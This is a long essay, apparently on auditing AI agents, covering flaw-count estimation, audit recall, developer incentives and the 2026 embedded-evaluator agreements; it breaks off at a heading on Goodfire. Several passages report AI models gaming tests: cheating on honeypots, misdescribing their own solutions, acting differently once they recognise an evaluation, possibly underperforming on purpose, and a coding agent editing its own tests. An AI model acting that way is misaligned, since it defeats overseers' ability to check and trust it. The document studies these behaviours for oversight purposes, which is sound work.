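Suppose the first search finds 24 flaws, the red team's separate work finds 18, and nine are on both lists. Together the teams have found 24 + 18 − 9 = 33 flaws. The red team found nine of the searchers' 24, or 37.5%. If it also found 37.5% of all the flaws, there are about 18/0.375 = 48 in total, and about 15 are still undiscovered. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 24 × 18/9.

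This formula tends to overestimate slightly when the counts are small. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 25 × 19/10 − 1 = 46.5. The margin of error is much larger than the correction. The usual approximation gives a standard error of about 7.6, so the total could plausibly be anything from the 33 already found to about 61.

The referee's decisions matter just as much. The basic estimate rises from 48 to 72 if a stricter referee accepts only six of the nine matches, and falls to 36 if a looser one finds 12. The referee should therefore decide what counts as the same flaw before seeing either list.

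The method assumes that a flaw's chance of appearing on one list is independent of its chance of appearing on the other. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easy to find and both teams find them. Suppose the agent really has 80 flaws, 20 easy and 60 hard. The searchers find 15 easy ones and nine hard ones, and the red team finds ten easy and eight hard. Each list is as long as before, and the expected overlap is 8.7, or about nine. The client would again estimate a total of 48, but 47 flaws would be missing instead of 15, nearly all of them hard to find.

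The basic formula instead overestimates the number of flaws when each method finds a different kind. Suppose there are 50 flaws. Thirty show up in ordinary work, and the searchers find 22 of these while the red team finds three. The other 20 appear only under attack, and the searchers find two while the red team finds 15. The lists again contain 24 and 18 flaws, but they will share only about four. The formula then gives 108, more than twice the real number.

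These errors don't reliably cancel out. A client combines search and red teaming because they find different things, so an overestimate is a serious possibility, but easy flaws also pull the estimate down. It helps to estimate each kind of flaw separately, and to compare the two searchers' lists with each other, since they had the same brief. The calculation leaves out flaws that neither team had any chance of finding, such as one with a trigger nobody tried. I would therefore treat a high estimate as a warning, but take little comfort from a low one.

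### When a clean result reassures

A report that lists no serious flaws is only as good as the audit's recall. Suppose the client believes beforehand that there is a 30% chance of a particular serious flaw. If an audit with 90% recall finds nothing, that chance falls to about 4%. With 50% recall it falls to about 18%. With 17% recall, the rate at which the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage game fully identified planted flaws, it falls only to about 26%, and the client has learned almost nothing. (These figures assume that the audit raises no false alarms.)

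Nobody can calculate recall from a clean report, because an auditor who misses every flaw will report the same thing as one who examines a system with no flaws. The client has to measure it. For example, a third person can plant flaws in 20 session records and mix them in with the rest. If the searchers find 15, their recall on that kind of flaw is about 75%, though with so few records it could be anywhere from 51% to 91%. For the red team, the client can supply an extra copy of the agent with a known vulnerability in its workspace. If the testers can't exploit it, their failure against the copy without it is little evidence that that copy is secure.

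Recall on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that a model conceals, and it can change when the model recognises a test. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) found that OpenAI's models respected warnings less often in tests than in real use, although the usual fear is that a model behaves better in a test. The gap appeared in all six models compared.

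Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. The model's success depended on what it guessed the test was for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it took the warning itself for a trick.

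Those figures alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose and telling it a wrong one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The pairing of test cases with real cases was approximate, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them even though it misjudged their failure rates.

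The feared effect does occur, however. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports on a honeypot, a test that leaves the model an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also cheated in almost none of the other honeypots, and peralice at first suspected that the grader had flagged those few cases wrongly. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary task with a weak scoring rule. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a good example of a nearly clean score that an auditor should not have accepted.

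Auditors can expect models to recognise tests more often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic admits in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can measure, and that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic now builds some test scenes from real internal transcripts. That should help, but Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that models can still recognise a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

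Test recognition also weakens the 3/n rule. Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 trials without a failure, but the agent mentions being tested in 80% of them. If its behaviour in those trials doesn't predict its behaviour in real use, only 600 trials count, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200. The limit could be higher still, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

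For the coding agent, the auditor should therefore record how often the agent's reasoning mentions a test and what it guesses the purpose to be, then report the results separately for each guess. The auditor should also repeat some trials with an added line that states the purpose, correctly in one set and wrongly in another. If the results barely change and match those from ordinary records, a clean result is stronger evidence. If the added line changes the agent's behaviour, the auditor should give the ordinary records much more weight than the trials.

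### What the report must state

The report should reproduce the client's original question and brief, with dates, followed by the version of the system and the records the auditor received. For every rate, it should give the number of trials and failures and the population from which the auditor drew the sample. For every red-team result, it should state what access the opponent was assumed to have, the routes tried and the attempts on each.

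An auditor who changes course during the audit should also state the rule for choosing the next test and whether the test cases came from real use. If the auditor used Zhou and colleagues' method, the report should give the minimum group size, the score threshold, the false-alarm rate and the budget m. They suggest repeating the analysis with other values when there is no good reason to choose a particular one, and the report should then show whether the conclusion still holds.

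For the coding agent, the central finding might read: "We saw no escape in 3,000 randomly drawn customer sessions, so the rate in such sessions is probably below one in 1,000. This limit does not apply to deliberate attacks. Testers tried 14 escape routes and two worked, both of which the developer has fixed. The two teams found 33 flaws, and we estimate 13 to 15 more remain, though the true number could be far higher. Searchers found 15 of 20 planted flaws. The agent mentioned a test in 12% of our trials."

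The report also has to list the questions the auditor could not answer. Apollo has promised to do this for its work at OpenAI. It also says, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that it can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For the coding agent, the report might disclose that the developer withheld one week of sessions from September, so readers would know that the random sample and the limit of one in 1,000 don't cover that week.

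## How the developer's incentives shape the audit, and what counters them

A developer may withhold a week of session records for a good reason, such as protecting a customer's private code, or because it wants to keep a bad week out of the report. Outsiders usually can't tell which. The developer also has several other ways to influence an audit without falsifying anything.

### Where the developer has influence

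Most developers choose their own auditors, and a company with several candidates can pick the one least likely to embarrass it. Auditors know what gets them hired, so the company doesn't have to ask for leniency. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

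Being paid by the developer adds to the pressure on an auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

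The fee for one audit may be the smallest part of a developer's financial influence over its auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that an auditor may rely on regular contracts from one company, own shares in it, or hope to work there later. Some auditors come from AI companies and can't sell their shares for a set period. As a warning, Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

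An auditor who takes no money from the developer still depends on it for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and doesn't name the evaluators, but the worry is reasonable. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no fee, yet their two return visits depended on an invitation from OpenAI.

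The developer usually controls the timing too. If the auditor of the coding agent gets access ten days before release, the auditor has no time for a long search, and the developer's staff will see any serious finding as a threat to the launch. If the audit happens three months before release, the developer may change the model afterwards, and the report will describe a version no customer uses. The contract should tie the start date to the delivery of a nearly final version and guarantee a minimum number of working days.

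### How the pressure differs by brief

The developer has the most influence over a red-team test before the work begins, when it can propose a target it has already defended well, though the target at least appears in the report.

An open-ended search has no target for the developer to steer, so the developer's influence comes through the records it provides. An auditor who receives 58 of the 60 days of coding-agent sessions may write an accurate report on those days and miss the one incident that mattered, in the other two. Missing records are harder for a reader to notice than a steered target, and the auditor may not know about them either. In claim verification, the developer can word its claim so that it is true but unimportant.

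Paying the auditor a flat fee for each flaw mostly rewards finding trivial ones. Suppose the client pays $1,000 per confirmed flaw, and a tester can find a misleading error message in the coding agent every two hours. That earns $500 an hour. If looking for a new way for the agent to escape its workspace takes 100 hours and succeeds one time in four, it earns an average of $2.50 an hour. The client would have to pay $200,000 per escape to match the hourly rate for error messages.

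The client could pay more for finding serious flaws, but then a lot of money depends on the severity grade, so someone independent has to assign it. For most audits, it's simpler to pay for the agreed hours and check the quality of the work separately.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor whom they hire and pay.

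Low prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work, even though the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the experiment's 473 plants for a new arrangement. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees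 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also took repeat readings at plants under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for particles in smoke, and 73% as only just within it. In the repeat readings, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

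The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new one, so the drop was not due only to better auditors joining.

Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audits it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the plants in the new arrangement. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the drop also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, although the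 researchers give good reasons to believe those readings were real.

The experiment can't show which part of the package worked, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have changed much, since auditors could simply have kept the money. The regulator was convinced enough to issue new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

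### What carries over to AI

The same firms reported differently once the plant no longer chose and paid them, which gives clients reason to worry about the contract even when they trust the auditor. The experiment also casts doubt on rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie recommend for AI auditors. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common. Rotation probably does little if the audited company picks the next auditor.

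Repeat checks only partly carry over from pollution audits to AI audits. A pollution reading has a right answer, so a second team can check it by measuring again ten days later. In an AI audit, a second team can likewise rerun the attacks in a red-team log, redraw a random sample or recheck a claim. But it can't check an open-ended search by repeating it, because two honest searchers may find quite different flaws. Planting known flaws in the records is a better test of whether the searchers did the work.

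Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all certified for the same routine job. AI has a few dozen auditing organisations worldwide, and they specialise. If only two can test for biological risks and one has just worked for the developer, a random draw achieves very little. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor surely does with a developer's internal systems.

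Honest reports may not change a developer's behaviour, so an AI audit needs a regulator, insurer or customer who will act on it. For the plants in the experiment, a bad audit could be expensive because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them at least once in the year before.

Even after the Gujarat reform, plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters just for the audit. An AI model that recognises a test creates a similar problem, even if the developer does nothing to prepare the model.

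### Paying investigators to disagree

The Gujarat reform tried to make auditors neutral, but economists have also argued for hiring investigators who each represent one side. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) presents the classic version of this argument, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends it.

Suppose a company is running a small trial of the coding agent and can ban it, extend it to all staff or continue the trial. Evidence of a serious flaw favours a ban, and evidence of large benefits favours extending it. If the board sees both kinds of evidence or neither, it continues the trial. The board can't tell how hard an investigator worked, and good evidence is hard to define in a contract, so the board can only tie pay to the final decision.

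If the bonus depends on a change of policy, a single neutral investigator who has found a serious flaw has a financial reason not to find large benefits as well. The two findings would cancel out, the trial would continue, and the investigator would get no bonus, just as if they had found nothing.

The effect can be large. Suppose investigating each side takes $10,000 of work and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. An investigator who looks at one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. One who looks at both earns it only if exactly one side produces evidence, which happens 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second investigation adds eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10,000/0.08 = $125,000 to make it worthwhile. On average, the board then pays 48% of $125,000, or $60,000, for $20,000 of work. If each side has a 50% or greater chance of producing evidence, no bonus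 is large enough to make the second investigation worthwhile.

With two investigators, the board can pay one only for a ban and the other only for an extension. Each succeeds if they find evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A bonus of about $41,700 is then enough, because it pays each investigator $10,000 on average, which covers the cost of the work.

This result depends on strict conditions. The two kinds of evidence must be independent, and the investigators must care only about average earnings, be protected from fines, and be unable to forge or hide evidence. If they can manipulate evidence, competition may backfire. Dur describes a model in which competition between political advisers makes them less willing to produce information.

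Beniers and colleagues add that if one investigator finds something early, the other can at best bring the decision back to the status quo, and will stop working unless that outcome is also rewarded. But then an investigator can earn money by doing nothing. They propose having the investigators work in turn, so that the board can set the second one's reward after seeing the first one's evidence. This saves money but takes longer, or leaves less time for each investigation.

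For a real audit, the argument supports a dedicated red team. The developer is already an advocate, with staff, money and an incentive to collect evidence in favor of release. A client who hires a single neutral auditor has nobody assigned to build the case against release. The red team can report first, and the developer can then answer each finding in writing.

However, red teaming fits only some of the conditions. A successful attack is hard to forge because a second person can repeat it from the log. The client can therefore pay for the demonstrated attack itself, which removes the original reason for hiring two sides. But the later paper *Partisan Advocates* finds that investigators with a side are still cheaper when contracts reward the information they provide. The condition that nobody hides evidence fails more seriously, because the developer holds most of the records and even a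 well-paid red team can't report on a complaint it never saw.

Beniers and colleagues mention an older model by the economists Milgrom and Roberts in which agents can conceal information but can't alter it. A decision maker who understands the agents' motives draws conclusions from what they leave out. A client can do the same by asking the developer to explain each withheld record and treating an unexplained gap as a reason for concern.

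### Changing who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie propose that a shared fund, rather than the developers, select and pay auditors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the spending figures they used in 2025, this came to between $10 million and $50 million per company. A separate nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for auditors, and take advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for auditors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.

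Siegel-Singh wants governments to contribute as well, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment. Pooling addresses the problem of developers paying their own auditors and, if the fund chooses the auditor, the problem of auditor shopping. It does less to secure access, because a developer in a voluntary fund could object to an auditor on security grounds or stop contributing, whereas plants in Gujarat had to accept the auditor assigned to them. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund. That is practical because its members have the money, but the Forum shouldn't then have a vote on who audits whom.

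A third party could assign auditors without a fund. A client buying the coding agent could ask an insurer or a university to draw one name from a list of qualified auditors, and have the developer pay a fixed fee in advance. The developer may reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest, but shouldn't be able to choose the replacement.

Some auditors refuse payment. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but someone else has to fund the work, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. Free services can also be valuable. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, accepted $400,000 of model use. An auditor who refuses fees should still disclose such benefits.

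Cooling-off periods reduce the lure of a later job with the developer. The auditor's staff would agree not to work for the developer for, say, a year after the report. But few people have the right skills, and developers are among their main employers, so a long ban might drive good people out of auditing. A sensible compromise would be a shorter ban for junior staff and a longer one for whoever signs the report. The same contract should also exclude from the audit anyone who has come from the developer and still owns shares in it.

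In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The signers also suggested admitting several groups, each with the same access as the developer's own safety staff. This could make it harder for a developer to punish a critical group by dropping it, because the others might make the same criticism. All the groups would still depend on the developer's goodwill, however.

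### Flaw reports from outsiders

Evaluators who have no contract with the developer don't risk losing one over what they report. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) argues that developers need these outside evaluators because their own teams can't cover everything. Longpre estimated that about a billion people used general-purpose AI systems, in so many languages that the internal testers probably didn't include a fluent speaker of each. Doctors, lawyers and journalists may also notice failures that a technical team would miss.

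In his April 2025 talk, Longpre said people who found a flaw usually kept quiet, emailed one company or posted about it on social media. He wants a standard report form with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and a system that passes each report to every company affected. The same attack may work on models from several developers. At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said it was unclear whom to tell when a flaw in one company's model also affects the products others have built on it, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

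Longpre also asks for a legal safe harbour, a promise that people who test a system in good faith won't face legal action for it. Researchers who look for ordinary software weaknesses often have this protection, and many can earn rewards. Longpre says Google alone paid them $12 million in a year. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued at the workshop that the law should explicitly protect research on other AI risks too, such as discrimination and harmful outputs.

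Open reporting can't replace an audit, because outsiders can only test what the public can reach, usually after release, and nobody knows how many people looked without finding anything. But their reports are a good source of leads for an open-ended search. An auditor can also ask the developer for every outside report about the coding agent and check how many it answered. This tests how the developer handles reports, and the result doesn't depend on whether the auditor happens to find flaws.

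### What worries developers

Developers have reasonable objections to deep access, and a client who ignores them will probably get less of it. The most serious is that secrets may reach a rival. The design of a leading model is among a developer's most valuable assets, and the same auditor may work for several competitors. Even a remark about which method a company has given up could save a rival months of work. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes how this concern affected the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Anthropic also withheld model architectures when it gave METR broad access, because it considers the risk of leaks high.

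Giving auditors access also creates security risks, because every extra account gives a thief another way in, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than the developer. The auditor's notes can also be dangerous if they contain a working attack that the developer hasn't blocked. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted methods of analysis, and they would require every auditor to have strong internal security. The auditor can also read sensitive records on the developer's machines and take away only notes that both sides have checked, though this gives the developer another chance to object to the contents.

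Unfocused requests can also take too much time, mainly in open-ended search. Suppose the auditor asks for every staff message that mentions the coding agent, and there are 40,000. At one minute per message, removing customer data and legal advice would take about 670 hours, longer than the 400-hour audit itself. The engineers who can explain the messages are also preparing the release. A random sample of 400 messages would take under seven hours, and the auditor could use it to decide where to look next.

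A developer's objections to sharing records are hard to judge from outside because they are also convenient excuses. The contract can require a written reason for each refusal and name someone both sides trust to review disputed records. That person only has to tell the auditor whether the reason holds and whether the record could change a finding, without sharing its contents.

### The OpenAI dismissals

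It can be hard to tell whether a developer is protecting secrets or putting pressure on an audit, as a dispute at OpenAI showed in the autumn of 2026. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and said in a statement on October 1 that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

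Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He had also complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

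Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any. He had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

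Wang told the Journal that OpenAI's stated reason in her case was her repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

OpenAI denies punishing the three researchers for speaking up. In an October 9 statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It said it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, and it was finalising contracts with more of them.

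The investigation followed a news story on September 1 about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model. According to Balesni, OpenAI suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, had leaked the information. Greenblatt denies it. Hindustan Times reports that some of the researchers had talked to him on the private messaging app Signal, using disappearing messages. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal for this, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

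Without the investigation file, outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it won't publish, and a company is entitled to control how staff handle its secrets. But dismissing an auditor's main contact without written reasons is likely to make other staff more careful about what they tell auditors, whatever the company intended. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. If they are, their fear would harm an open-ended search most, because it relies on engineers volunteering that something looked wrong.

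Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would protect both sides. For the coding agent, the contract could name one approved messaging system that keeps records, list the few subjects staff may not discuss, and let the auditor interview people without a manager present. The contract should also require the developer to tell the client if it disciplines or removes anyone who worked with the auditor, and to give the reason in writing.

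## What the 2026 agreements let auditors do

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei also wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

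The contracts took longer, and two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 and OpenAI on November 16. Their terms differ most in how far an auditor can investigate a finding.

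### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. Reuters reports that lowest-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they may challenge these publicly. Top-tier evaluators have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

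Six METR staff are in the top tier. They have office space, company hardware and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

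Anthropic can't block METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

These terms come closest to what an open-ended search needs. An auditor who had them for the coding agent could notice the test-editing in the session records, talk to the engineer who complained about it, establish that no manager replied, and publish all of this. The main drawback is the embedded team's isolation. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, so a second person to confirm a flaw would presumably have to be one of the six.

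SecureBio's verification of claims in one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report falls in the lowest tier. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. A right to redact dangerous biological details would be enough to protect against careless handling by a new evaluator, which is a good reason for Anthropic to read the text first but doesn't require a right to approve the whole report. An evaluator that needs the company's approval to publish and hopes for more access has two reasons to be gentle, and readers of a favourable review can't know whether Anthropic would have approved a harsh one.

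Faculty, Accenture's AI business, has the most adversarial brief of Anthropic's evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), its work includes testing the safeguards around models, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic pays for the work itself, despite supporting pooled funding. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture could easily survive losing one client, but Faculty's project leads may have more at stake.

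### What METR could publish in November

A developer can redact much of an audit's evidence even when it has no say over the conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI speeds up AI research at the company. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

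In this assessment, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", although three weeks earlier it had announced only narrow categories for redaction. The assessment may have had its own terms, but nearly everything an auditor sees inside a developer is non-public, so this wording puts almost no limit on redaction.

METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. This is much better than silence, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it. Readers can't weigh that evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

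The assessment also answered one set question. An auditor can have deep access and still not be carrying out an open-ended search.

### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. OpenAI and each assessor first agree on a scope, which determines the access. An assessor who finds something outside that scope must ask for more access.

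OpenAI had given outsiders access to its systems before. METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in its agent monitoring that summer, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, The Straits Times reports.

#### Apollo Research

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, mainly to verify the four claims about subversion, with some red teaming. thezvi quotes Apollo's plan for two reports, one on the incentives that training created and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversive reasoning.

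A single counterexample would refute any of these claims, but no amount of checking can fully confirm them. Two of them are also linked. For the first stage, OpenAI promises to share its monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged with Apollo. If Apollo later relied only on flagged behaviours to check whether models attempted subversion during internal use, it would miss every attempt the monitors missed, so it would also need a random sample of unflagged records.

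The agreement's strictest rules for Apollo concern interviews. Suppose an engineer who is not on OpenAI's pre-approved list tells an Apollo researcher that the coding agent edits its own tests. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that engineer. Apollo can then publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

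The attestation rule is defensible because engineers can be wrong about systems they don't work on, and outsiders can later hold the company to a formal statement. The requirement to involve OpenAI first is much more damaging, because the company then learns which employee came forward. Few people will volunteer on those terms, especially in the same autumn that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over how they shared information.

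Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. A developer could use one of those grounds to withhold almost any internal record.

#### METR

METR's work at OpenAI is an open-ended search within a fixed scope. It covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. The scope explicitly includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

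This is freer than the work that OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* described as open-ended, in which outside teams chose their methods but assessed a particular capability. In the Hugging Face investigation, investigators couldn't run the model behind most of the agents. METR can now sample outputs from checkpoints and test its explanations of the behaviour it finds.

If METR finds that a model learned to hide failed tests, it can examine how the behavior developed during this run, but it has no agreed right to check whether the same thing happened in other runs or what managers did about it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitors but haven't settled its scope.

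#### Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. The lab's staff will see selected tests, a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They will also be able to use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' unedited reasoning.

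This is closest to claim verification, because Transluce checks whether the tests measure what OpenAI uses them to measure. It may also apply some of its own tools, which gives it a limited chance to find behaviour that the tests don't cover.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish any results on internal-only models. This may be the most harmful restriction in the November agreements, because developers use their newest models internally before anyone outside can. Under a clause like this, an auditor could have studied the research model behind the Hugging Face attack but would not have been allowed to publish its findings about the model's behaviour.

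Other terms are better. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect release decisions. It could then check whether managers ignore the results of good tests, which the pilot can't detect.

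#### Goodfire

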